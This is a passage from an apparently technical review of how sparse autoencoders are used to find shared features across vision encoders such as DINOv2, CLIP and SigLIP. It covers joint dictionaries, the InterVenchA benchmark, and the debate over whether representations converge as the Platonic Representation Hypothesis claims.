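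Even a perfect score on such a test would not answer another objection. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SPARC and universal SAEs align features only by their position in the list, since each encoder keeps its own encoding map and decoder. This is less of a drawback for comparing encoders than for building a single reusable dictionary, because a feature's direction has to differ between encoders anyway.

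### From three encoders to ten

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also trained SPARC on larger groups. One run covered five vision encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP2, a supervised ViT and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. These are the R² scores for the first four, with the encoder that supplied the code at the top of each column:

| Reconstructed encoder | CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP2 | ViT |
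| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| DINOv2 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

These scores are much higher than those of the universal SAE in the previous section, but they measure something different. SPARC selects the features in a CLIP code using scores from all five encoders, including the one being reconstructed. When a CLIP code is used to reconstruct DINOv2's vector, it therefore already contains some information about that vector. This applies to every pair, so the differences between pairs may still be meaningful. CLIP and SigLIP2, which both learned from captions, reconstruct each other best.

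The largest run covered ten encoders, five for images and five for text. DINOv2's R² from its own code fell to 0.38, and from the other vision encoders' codes to about 0.25. The R² of CLIP's vision encoder from its own code fell to 0.56, while the text encoders stayed between 0.70 and 0.79. One possible reason is that the text encoders make up half the total score, so the selected features describe captions better than pictures. Using the same 64 places for ten encoders could also be enough to lower the scores.

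Joint selection does not always prevent bad reconstructions. In a run with only DINOv2, Swin and the ViT, Swin's R² was −1.57 even from its own code, although it reached 0.58 in the run with five vision encoders. Each run used only one seed, so it isn't clear whether the negative score was due to chance.

### Penalising differences between codes

A softer approach is to compute each code separately and reward similar codes for matching inputs. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, for the images and captions of a single model such as CLIP. They add this term to the usual loss:

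−β · (average cosine between the image's code and the caption's code)

The weight β is about 0.0001. It has to be small because encoders can easily make their codes similar without learning anything, by keeping the same features active on every input. The researchers tried a range of weights and chose the largest that lowered the explained variance by less than 0.05.

They first tested whether the term produces false shared features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. When the shared features had the same direction for images and text, the term raised the accuracy of the recovered codes from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the term.

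Forcing the encoders to use the same features lowered R² on CLIP only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.84, but changed which features connected images with their captions. The contribution to image-caption similarity from features active for both rose from 0.33 to 4.2 times the contribution from features active for only one. On SigLIP, this ratio rose only from 1.4 to 2.2. Two dictionaries can evidently reconstruct a model about equally well and still lead to different conclusions about what is shared.

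Dhimoila and colleagues extended the idea to different encoders by penalising the squared difference between their codes:

‖z₁ − z₂‖²

This penalty is stricter than the cosine because it also requires the coefficients to be equally large. But the directions need a fixed length, or training could cut the penalty to a quarter by halving all coefficients and doubling the length of all directions.

Either penalty acts only during training, unlike SPARC's joint selection. After training, each encoder's code depends only on that encoder, so researchers can check on new images whether the codes agree.

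### Mapping encoders into a language model's dictionary

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid learning a new dictionary at all. Their method, VISTA, uses an SAE that other researchers had already trained on a language model's responses to text, and whose features already have written descriptions. A linear map turns a vision encoder's tokens into inputs for the language model. Training changes only this map, using the loss

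L = (error in predicting the answer or caption) + ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

where e is an image token inside the language model. The second term, averaged over several layers, pushes the image tokens towards vectors that the text dictionary can reconstruct. With DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 2 2B, this roughly tripled how often the strongest features described something visible in the image.

The researchers repeated this for CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learns to predict the representations of hidden image regions. Each encoder had its own map, and no term in the loss rewarded agreement between encoders. All three maps lead into the same dictionary, so the encoders' features can be compared by name.

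The encoders differed mainly in where the features were active. Kravets and colleagues selected strongly active features whose descriptions matched an object in a COCO photograph, and checked whether the most active token lay inside COCO's box around that object. The token was inside the box in 93% of cases for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP. If the boxes covered a fifth of the picture on average, CLIP's result would be no better than picking a patch at random.

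Edits showed the same difference. The researchers tried to remove or replace an object in the language model's description by changing only the tokens at the object's location. Another language model scored each result from 0 for failure to 2 for a clean edit:

| Encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |

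Kravets and colleagues attribute this to training, since CLIP's loss, unlike DINOv2's, rewards only a good summary of the whole image. The language model may also contribute, since it can move information between image tokens. CLIP's accuracy improved with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2's.

If CLIP often stores information about a cat on a patch that doesn't show the cat, comparing encoders patch by patch will understate how much they share. Both encoders could have a cat feature that is active on the same photographs but rarely on the same patches. Comparing whole images as well would help distinguish this case from one where CLIP lacks the feature.

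VISTA can't show how many features the encoders share overall. Its dictionary comes from text, so it lacks visual features that the language model doesn't represent, which may include the perspective features that Thasarathan and colleagues found in DINOv2. The maps were also trained on the same captions and answers, which could make the encoders look more alike than they were before.

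## Testing whether joint features correspond

A joint dictionary uses the same feature numbers for all encoders, but feature 500 may still respond to different things in DINOv2 and SigLIP. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that researchers use "alignment" for two properties, and that most methods train for only one. They measured both properties on a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and found that a dictionary can do well on one property while failing on the other.

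### Translation and concept consistency

Suppose two encoders turn the same image into the vectors x₁ and x₂. Their SAEs compute the codes z₁ and z₂, and D₁ and D₂ are the decoders. The two properties are

translation: D₂z₁ = x₂ and D₁z₂ = x₁

concept consistency: z₁ = z₂

Translation means that either encoder's code is enough to reconstruct the other encoder's vector. Concept consistency means that both encoders activate the same features equally strongly. To train for translation, researchers add the squared error of this reconstruction to the loss. To train for concept consistency, they add the squared difference between the two encoders' codes.

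Both properties also have a weaker form, which compares whole collections of images instead of single ones:

distributional translation: D₂z₁ has the same distribution as x₂, and D₁z₂ the same as x₁

distributional consistency: z₁ has the same distribution as z₂

This form needs no pairs, so the two encoders can process different images. If a property holds for every image, it also holds for the distributions, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the features for cats and dogs are active equally often and equally strongly. If SigLIP's SAE swapped their positions, each position would keep the same distribution of coefficients, but DINOv2's cat feature would be in the same position as SigLIP's dog feature. The firing entropy that Thasarathan and colleagues report has the same weakness.

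### When one property implies the other

If both SAEs reconstruct their own encoder perfectly, consistency implies translation. With z₁ = z₂,

D₂z₁ = D₂z₂ = x₂

The other direction starts from D₂z₁ = x₂ = D₂z₂. This implies z₁ = z₂ only if D₂ is injective, meaning that it never maps two different codes to the same vector. An overcomplete dictionary can't be injective over all codes, so translation can be perfect even if the two codes have no active feature in common.

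Sparsity could still make the argument work, because D₂ has to be injective only on the sparse codes that occur. Two artificial experiments by Dhimoila and colleagues suggest that it doesn't do so reliably. In one, the data had 384 dimensions and the dictionaries had 3,072 features. Training for translation gave a score of 0.99 on translation and 0.00 on consistency, while training for consistency gave 0.98 on translation and 0.99 on consistency. In the other, the data had 64 dimensions and the dictionaries had at most 64 features, so the decoders could be injective. There, training for translation alone put 97.5% of the shared features at the same position in both codes. The theory predicts this pattern, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

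### What InterVenchA transfers between encoders

The true features of a real encoder are unknown, so Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark, InterVenchA, from image labels. Most of its tests use one encoder to fit a classifier or choose which features to remove, then apply the result to another encoder without further training.

One test uses a sparse probe, a classifier that predicts an ImageNet class from only a few features. If αᵢ is the weight of feature i for some class, the score for that class is either

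Σ αᵢzᵢ, computed from the code, or

x · Σ αᵢdᵢ, computed from the encoder's own vector

To test consistency, the benchmark learns the weights on, for example, DINOv2's codes and applies them to SigLIP's. This works only if features with the same number carry the same information about the class. To test translation, it uses the same weights to combine SigLIP's directions and applies the result to SigLIP's vectors. The translation test doesn't use SigLIP's codes, so it can succeed even when the two models' codes disagree.

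Two further tests remove features. In the first, called unlearning, the benchmark finds the features that predict facial attributes in CelebA for one encoder and removes the features with the same numbers from another. A good removal destroys the second encoder's ability to recognise those attributes but leaves its ImageNet accuracy intact. The second test does the same for ten random ImageNet classes against all the others. In both cases the score is

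u · f

where u is the share of the wanted accuracy that survives and f is the share of the unwanted accuracy that disappears. Keeping 90% and destroying 80% scores 0.72, while a half-success on both counts scores only 0.25.

The consistency score is the mean of these three tests on codes. The translation score averages the three tests on vectors with the R² of the translated vectors and their faithfulness. Faithfulness measures how well the translated vectors work in place of the originals. It depends on the loss of an ImageNet classifier for the ViT and DINOv2, and on the original training loss for SigLIP. Faithfulness is 0 if translation does no better than a code of zeros and 1 if it does as well as the original vectors.

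SAEs trained without any alignment score 0 on consistency but 0.137 on translation. The 0.137 comes entirely from faithfulness, which is 0.69 even for these unrelated codes, so a translation score of about 0.14 means failure.

### Whether people see the same correspondence

Dhimoila and colleagues also asked eight volunteers, recruited from colleagues and relatives, to judge features by eye. On each of 2,063 trials, a volunteer saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one encoder, then chose the more similar of two sets of images from another encoder. One set belonged to the feature with the same number and the other to a random feature, so guessing would be right half the time.

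| Features | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| Probe accuracy above 90% in both encoders | 66.5% |
| Probe accuracy above 90% in one encoder, below 20% in the other | 58.6% |
| From SAEs without alignment training | 51.7% |

After adjusting for differences between participants and between features, the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high in the first group as in the second, and 2.75 times as high as in the third. The benchmark's ranking therefore partly agrees with what people see. But even in the best group, people chose the random feature a third of the time. Some features may be hard to recognise from any set of images, and a comparison between two sets from the same encoder would have shown how often this happens. The study also checked only probe transfer, not the removal tests or R².

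### Training for one property does not give the other

The main experiments used SAEs with 6,144 features, trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet images with one vector per image. All the runs trained for reconstruction, and they differed in what else the loss contained:

| Added to the loss | Translation | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
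| Consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Distributional translation | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Distributional consistency | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Both distributional terms | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| All four terms, 1 image in 10 paired | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| All four terms, 1 image in 100 paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| All four terms, 1 image in 1,000 paired | 0.602 | 0.544 |

It is unsurprising that translation gives little consistency when the dictionary is overcomplete. It is more surprising when consistency gives little translation, because the proof that consistency implies translation doesn't need an injective decoder. But the proof does need the codes to be equal, and partial agreement may not be enough. Suppose SigLIP's vector is a + b, where a and b are perpendicular and equally long. DINOv2's code has the right features for a, but its other features make SigLIP's decoder add an unrelated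 vector c instead of b. If c is as long as b and perpendicular to it, the squared error ‖b − c‖² equals ‖a + b‖², so R² is about zero even though the codes agree on half of the variance.

The consistency score of 0.602 is puzzling. In that run, probes trained on one encoder's codes reportedly scored 0.46 on another encoder's codes but zero on those of the original encoder. One of these figures may be a mistake, since a probe should not work better on an encoder it was not trained on. The run with 1 image in 100 paired has more believable accuracies of 0.75 on the same encoder and 0.72 on another. In that dictionary, the features that identify ImageNet classes correspond across encoders almost as well as the test can show.

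Matching distributions without any pairs never produced consistency. Distributional translation did reach 0.524 on translation, and its probes identified the right ImageNet class 30% of the time in the other encoder, far above chance. But its R² was zero, and the gain vanished when the researchers added distributional consistency. They also tried training for a round trip, in which an encoder's vector goes through the other encoder's space and back:

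D₁E₂(D₂E₁(x₁)) = x₁

Here E₁ and E₂ compute the codes. This scored 0.072 on translation and zero on consistency, because translating back can undo any scrambling introduced by the first translation.

Pairing one image in 100, or about 12,000 images, was enough to establish the correspondence. The scores matched or exceeded those from training on pairs alone with every image paired. The paired images contributed most to the scores, but without the distributional terms the scores fell short of those from pairing every image.

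### Whether the training invents agreement

A loss that rewards agreement might produce shared features where the encoders have none. Dhimoila and colleagues checked this on the smaller artificial data, where they knew which features both sources shared. When 8 of the 32 features in each source were shared, training for translation put 97.5% of those at the same position and still recovered 98.8% of the private ones, but R² fell from 0.994 to 0.847. When no features were shared, a permutation test found no correlated positions in any of five runs, whether the researchers trained for translation, for consistency or with all the terms together.

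This is reassuring, but the dictionaries had room for every feature. An SAE on a real encoder probably does not have room for them all, and shared features have an advantage when space is limited.

In the same experiment, when all 32 features were shared but the SAEs were trained only for reconstruction, just 2.5% of features ended up at the same position in both codes. The permutation test still found significant correlations at about 26 of the 32 positions, even though those positions held different features. With 20,000 test examples, even a weak correlation between different features can be significant, so significance alone is poor evidence that two features match.

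An alignment term doesn't always help on real data either. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) tested one on a single SAE for images and captions. Accuracy on an SAE-based version of zero-shot ImageNet classification went from 15.7% to 13.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. A different term, which encourages an image and its caption to activate the same groups of features, raised accuracy to 26.6%.

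### Universal SAEs, crosscoders and the coupled SAE

Dhimoila and colleagues call their method the coupled SAE. Each encoder keeps its own encoding map and decoder, and the loss combines reconstruction with all four alignment terms. They compared the version in which 1 image in 100 was paired against two other methods. One was a universal SAE, which trains for translation, and the other was a crosscoder, which adds the encoders' contributions into one code. They measured quality as the average score on the same kinds of test within a single encoder.

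| Method | Quality | Translation | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal SAE | 0.895 | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.887 | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, separate codes | 0.860 | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Coupled SAE | 0.893 | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The coupled SAE's leads of 0.001 are too small to count as wins. Its advantage is matching the universal SAE on translation and the crosscoder on consistency with far fewer pairs than either.

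The universal SAE has a consistency of 0.435, twice the 0.217 of the coupled SAE trained only for translation. One reason may be that its update rule discourages encoders from using different features for the same thing. But 0.435 is little more than half of what the coupled SAE achieves when it is not trained only for translation, so a universal SAE's success at translation is not good evidence that its features correspond one by one.

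When each encoder has to produce its own code, the crosscoder's consistency falls to zero. This doesn't prove that the encoders lack common features, because the crosscoder never trained on separate codes, and removing one encoder's contribution can change which features are active. But the 0.794 applies only to the code computed from the sum of the encoders' contributions. If DINOv2 alone activates a crosscoder feature that also helps to reconstruct SigLIP, the feature will look shared even though nothing in SigLIP's vector activates it.

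The same question applies to *SPARC*, which selects active features using all encoders' scores together. Dhimoila and colleagues didn't include *SPARC* in their comparison. To claim that two encoders share a feature, researchers should compute each code from one encoder alone and compare the codes on the same images.

### Why studies disagree about universal SAEs

*SPARC* reports much worse results for universal SAEs, with a label overlap of 0.22 against 0.80 for its own method. *SPARC* included CLIP's text encoder and trained on Open Images, while Dhimoila and colleagues used three vision encoders and ImageNet. The text encoder is probably not the main problem, because in a separate *SPARC* run with only DINOv2, Swin and a ViT, the universal SAE still had an R² of just 0.18 for DINOv2 and 0.26 for the ViT when reconstructing each from its own codes. The universal SAE in the study by Dhimoila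 and colleagues was close in quality to SAEs without alignment within each encoder, so it had evidently trained better than the one in *SPARC*.

The same dictionary could also score poorly on label overlap but reasonably well on InterVenchA. The half of the universal SAE's features that were active in only one or two encoders lower its average label overlap, but a sparse probe can leave them out and use only the few features that predict a class.

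A third comparison used the same three kinds of encoder as Dhimoila and colleagues and measured translation by R² alone. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* reports the following averages:

| Method | R² from the encoder's own code | R² from another encoder's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate SAEs | 0.71 | not applicable |
| Universal SAE | 0.61 | 0.20 |
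| *SPARC* | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Here the universal SAE reconstructed each encoder well but translated poorly, scoring 0.20 compared with an average of about 0.33 in the original study. *SPARC*'s score may again benefit from joint selection. The paper's own method learns one dictionary shared by all encoders and a private one for each. The shared dictionary gives an R² of 0.54, which the paper compares with the last column, but this is not a translation score because it is computed from each encoder's own code.

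Each of the three studies evaluates its own method, and none tests universal SAEs, crosscoders, *SPARC* and the coupled SAE together. The universal SAE in the study by Dhimoila and colleagues seems less likely to have been poorly trained, because Thomas Fel co-wrote both that study and the original universal SAE paper.

### What labels can't test

InterVenchA measures features by their use for recognising ImageNet classes and facial attributes, so its scores would barely change whether or not the perspective features that Thasarathan and colleagues found in DINOv2 corresponded across encoders. Using ImageNet classes may also favour agreement, since ImageNet influenced the training images of both the ViT and DINOv2. And because the tests use one vector per image, they can't show whether two features respond to the same part of an image.

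Proxy scores like these can also fail to distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) checked several measures on SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2, and only the paper's own measure reliably made this distinction. That is a good reason to run InterVenchA on untrained SAEs as well. Klotz and colleagues also created pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. Such pairs could test correspondence more directly, for example by changing only the colour of a bird and checking whether the same feature changes in both encoders.

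The published scores are averages over all pairs of the three encoders, so they don't show whether SigLIP has more in common with DINOv2 or with the ViT. They also don't measure how many features correspond. A few hundred well-matched features that cover the ImageNet classes could produce a high consistency score even if thousands of others had no counterpart.

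## What agreement between dictionaries says about converging representations

If encoders trained in different ways keep yielding the same features, one explanation is that there is a best way to represent the visual world and good encoders are approaching it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that neural networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should come to represent whatever produced them.

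The convergence hypothesis is about whole representations, and most tests of it don't use dictionaries. Shared features can support it only with further assumptions.

### The original measure and evidence

Huh and colleagues compared networks by asking which images each one places close together. For every image i, they found the k nearest images according to network 1, N₁(i), and the k nearest according to network 2, N₂(i). The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

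mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

Here n is the number of images. A score of 1 means that the networks agree on every neighbour.

Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision models, using photographs of places. The models that did well on the most tasks were the most similar to one another. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using images and captions from Wikipedia, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether that is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

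They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised network that learns which observations occur close together in time. Its vectors f(a) and f(b) for two observations end up satisfying

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ) + constant

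where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The right-hand side depends only on the world, as long as each observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. Two networks of this kind would therefore agree even if one saw images and the other read text.

Real encoders fit this argument only loosely. A classifier trained on labels doesn't learn this way. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that CLIP and SigLIP adjust the scale t in their losses during training, which changes the solution. They also know of no evidence that vectors with a few thousand coordinates could reproduce such a table for billions of observations.

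If two encoders had converged completely, with exactly the same inner products apart from a constant, one encoder's vectors would be a rotated and shifted copy of the other's. SAEs trained on them should then agree on features as much as two SAEs trained on the same encoder with different seeds. Such agreement wouldn't imply complete convergence, because two encoders can have the same features and arrange them differently.

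### Neighbours, distances and scale

In 2026, several groups re-examined the evidence. One concern was a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the similarities between all pairs of images instead of only the nearest neighbours:

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

K₁ and K₂ are tables of the inner products between every pair of images, calculated after subtracting each network's average vector. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries.

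Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher scores by chance. If two networks' vectors for n images vary along p₁ and p₂ effective dimensions, shuffling one network's images so that they no longer match the other's still leaves an average CKA of √(p₁p₂)/(n − 1). With 1,024 images and 200 effective dimensions in each network, that is about 0.20. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours, however wide the networks are. Deeper networks also have more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

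To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the images and recalculated the entire comparison, including the choice of the best layers. If c is the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

max( 0, (s − c) / (1 − c) )

where s is the original score. They tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterwards only 0.45. For mKNN the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

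Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this conclusion. They argue that the layers with the most effective dimensions tend to set the threshold c, even if the highest real score comes from other layers. Calibration can then reverse a trend, as it did in one family of language models, where a rising trend of 0.68 became a falling one of −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibrating CKA did not reverse the trend. Whether networks converge in their overall geometry is therefore unresolved.

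Measured agreement also depends on the size of the image collection. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, so two networks may agree simply because both put vehicles near other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million image-caption pairs. With ten neighbours, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

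In a control comparison on the enlarged collections, pairs of models with the same kind of input, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's vision encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. They shared about four to six neighbours out of ten, even with a million or more images to choose from. The collapse in agreement between image and text models is therefore no reason to expect a similar collapse between two vision encoders.

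In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked whether agreement stops at local neighbourhoods. For each network, they built the shortest tree of links connecting all 1,024 images, then counted the links that two networks shared. In the same kind of vision-language comparison, across 204 pairs, this score rose with model size and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN. They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. With weights set so that a mismatch of about 10% cut a link's weight to roughly a third, only 35% of the tree score and 39% of the mKNN score remained. Stricter weights necessarily lower the scores, but they also flattened the trend with model size, which is better evidence that distances converge less than neighbours do.

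The tree may be a less independent test than it seems. Every shortest tree links each image to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by two networks. Most of the tree score therefore repeats what a nearest-neighbour score would show.

Different training objectives could explain why neighbours agree better than distances. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that two contrastive losses can lead to squared distances D and D′ related by

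D′ = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.2 and 2 become about 0.36 and 1.73. The ratio between them falls from ten to less than five, but their order stays the same. Each input would have the same neighbours in both networks, but CKA would stay below 1 however much data the networks were trained on.

### Why whole-space scores and features can disagree

None of these measures counts features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what CKA measures when an encoder represents more features than it has dimensions. Let Gᵢⱼ be the inner product of the directions of features i and j in one encoder, and Hᵢⱼ the same for the other. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, with coefficients that average zero, then

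CKA ≈ Σ GᵢⱼHᵢⱼ / √( Σ Gᵢⱼ² · Σ Hᵢⱼ² )

The CKA score depends on both which features the encoders have and how the features' directions are arranged. If both encoders have the same n features but represent them along random directions in m dimensions, with m much smaller than n, CKA is only about m/n. For 7,680 features in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.1.

Here is a smaller, invented case. Two encoders each represent the same four features in a plane, at these angles:

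| Feature | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes | 0° | 0° |
| Blue | 45° | 90° |
| Fur | 90° | 45° |
| Wheels | 135° | −45° |

Suppose that only one feature is active at a time and that coefficients are as often negative as positive. Each feature has its own line in the plane, so an SAE that allows negative coefficients could recover the same codes from both encoders. But the entries of G and H are cosines of the angles between features, and these cosines differ between the two encoders. The products GᵢⱼHᵢⱼ sum to 4 and the squared entries of each matrix sum to 8, so CKA is 4/√(8 × 8) = 0.5.

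Two other encoders have four dimensions each, with a separate axis for every feature, and share three of their four features. The products add up to 3, each sum of squares is 4, and CKA is 0.75. This pair shares fewer features than the previous pair but has a higher CKA. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with many more features.

Two encoders can also have a high CKA score while sharing few features. For example, two encoders might each have 100 features, all on separate axes, with only one feature in common. If that feature has 20 times the variance of each of the others, CKA is 20²/(20² + 99), or 0.80, although 99% of the features differ. A few directions can dominate real comparisons too. In a vision-language comparison on ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues found that three directions accounted for 80% of CKA's weight.

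Two dictionaries can differ even when whole-space agreement is perfect. An encoder compared with itself has a CKA and an mKNN of 1, yet two TopK dictionaries that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 had a mean matched cosine of only 0.54.

In real models, features often agree better than the vectors they come from. Bangachev and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features on each of 30 sets of image and text vectors, and compared them on COCO. For most pairs, mKNN was higher on the SAE codes than on the original vectors, especially between models with different kinds of input. The exceptions were mainly pairs with the same kind of input, so the gain for two vision encoders is less certain. MAE, the encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, agreed unusually poorly with other models on the original vectors, but this gap was much smaller on the codes.

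Part of this gain might come from filtering. Bangachev and colleagues dropped features active on more than 10% of the data, which could remove part of what each model adds to nearly every vector. In a separate experiment, subtracting the average vector raised agreement for every pair of models. Comparing the codes with centred vectors, or rebuilding the original vectors without the dropped features, would show how much the sparse codes contribute by themselves.

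Liu and colleagues also tested DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one encoder's SAE code predicted the other encoder's activations better than the first encoder's raw activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs jointly to reconstruct both encoders, so training had pushed each code to carry information about the other encoder. The code also had twice as many coordinates as the activations, which gives a regression more predictors. The result fits their theory but isn't independent evidence that the encoders share features.

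### From shared features to convergence

The argument for convergence depends on four claims: differently trained encoders share many features, this agreement does not come from the comparison method or from shared training conditions, it increases as encoders improve, and their representations approach the structure of the world.

There is good evidence that encoders share some features. Units for simple visual properties recur in very different networks, and joint dictionaries contain features that respond to the same things in DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. It is much less clear how many features they share, because few comparisons include a ceiling measured across seeds.

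Evidence that agreement increases with model scale or performance is mixed, and hardly any of it concerns dictionaries. The strongest of the 78 vision models agreed most on neighbours, and Bangachev and colleagues found higher agreement when both models in a pair had trained on more data. But Mahner and colleagues found that neither size nor ImageNet accuracy predicted how far a vision model's dimensions recurred in others. Dravid and colleagues found that larger networks had more neurons in common, but that these made up a smaller fraction of all their neurons. These studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict one another. A decisive test would be to train SAEs with several seeds on small, medium and large encoders from two families, and check whether the share of matched features gets closer to the ceiling as encoder size increases. Dictionary size would complicate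 this test, because a larger encoder may have more features and a dictionary of fixed size would then capture a smaller fraction of them.

Agreement also can't show what the encoders are converging towards. If boats nearly always appear on water in the training photographs, two encoders may both learn a single feature for boats and water together. Their dictionaries would match perfectly on this feature, even though it reflects a pattern in the photographs rather than a property of boats.

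Some methods for finding shared features assume that models' representations converge. Dhimoila and colleagues state that their framework assumes a version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which independently trained models recover the same set of concepts. This is a reasonable basis for building a dictionary, but a successful result can confirm the assumption only if the experiment could also have shown it to be wrong.

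### Rival explanations and their controls

Dictionaries may agree partly because their encoders were trained on similar images. Many encoders learn from photographs collected on the web, and some training sets overlap. The most direct control is to train encoders on sets with no images in common and compare them with encoders trained on the same images. Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Huh and colleagues cite work by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet to the later layers of one trained on pictures of places. The combined network still worked well with a simple learned map between the two parts, so the two networks had compatible representations. In the bird experiments by Kondapaneni and colleagues, however, changing the training images altered the learned concepts more than changing the seed did. Apparently no one has compared SAE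 features across modern encoders with fully separate training images. Even in such a comparison, both sets would probably contain the kinds of things people like to photograph.

Two ViTs could have similar features without much learning, because both cut images into patches and process them in similar ways. One way to test this is to look at untrained networks, whose dimensions hardly recurred in the comparison of 162 vision models. Another is to compare transformers with convolutional networks. Mahner and colleagues did so and found that, among models trained on ImageNet classification, the type of network made no significant difference to universality. Their ranking of models by universality also changed little when they left out entire families of models, with a correlation of 0.83. Architecture therefore seems unlikely to explain the broad dimensions that recur across models. These results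 don't settle whether it explains the finer features of SAEs, because the main joint dictionaries for patches cover only ViTs. Extending those dictionaries to an untrained ViT and a trained convolutional network would test whether the shared features come from architecture or training.

**The images used for comparison.** If a collection shows boats only on water, a boat feature and a water feature can look identical, and a small collection can make rough agreement look precise. Researchers can repeat the comparison on other images, enlarge the collection, and add pictures that separate objects that usually appear together. They have done the first two for other measures. Mahner and colleagues got a similar ranking of models with ObjectNet's images, and Koepke and colleagues showed that neighbour agreement between vision encoders persists in a much larger collection. Klotz and colleagues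 made synthetic image pairs that could be used for the third check, but so far they have used the pairs only to evaluate SAEs.

The training objective of a joint dictionary favours features that several encoders can use. Bangachev and colleagues avoided this bias by training separate SAEs. They matched the features of each pair one-to-one and compared the total similarity with that of matches made after shuffling the images. The real matches scored thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled ones. Chance therefore can't explain all the agreement, but with so many images even modest correlations would be far above chance. The score also doesn't measure what fraction of the features match. For joint dictionaries, the equivalent control is to train on deliberately mismatched images or to include an untrained encoder. Dhimoila and colleagues found no false matches in a check on artificial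 data, but nobody seems to have run this control on real encoders yet.

Common features recur more reliably between seeds and have more chances to be active together, so a study that examines only the most active features will find more agreement than one that covers the whole dictionary. The remedy is to compare features of similar frequency and measure a separate seed ceiling for each frequency range. Bangachev and colleagues partly addressed the problem by removing very common and very rare features, but their matching score still gives most weight to features with large coefficients because it sums products of coefficients across the whole dictionary. There appears to be no full comparison across frequency ranges for any pair of vision encoders.

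### Properties of the world or products of training

Bangachev and colleagues make the most explicit case that recurring features belong to the world. They describe an encoder's vector for an image as

x = A(z ∘ s) + e

Here z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the image has, such as "striped" or "contains a dog", and ∘ multiplies each attribute by its strength in s. z is the same for every encoder, but the strengths s, the directions in A and the error e can differ. Images with many attributes in common will be close together in every good encoder, but their exact distances will depend on A and s. This would explain why encoders agree about neighbours more than about distances, and why recovering z with an SAE can raise agreement.

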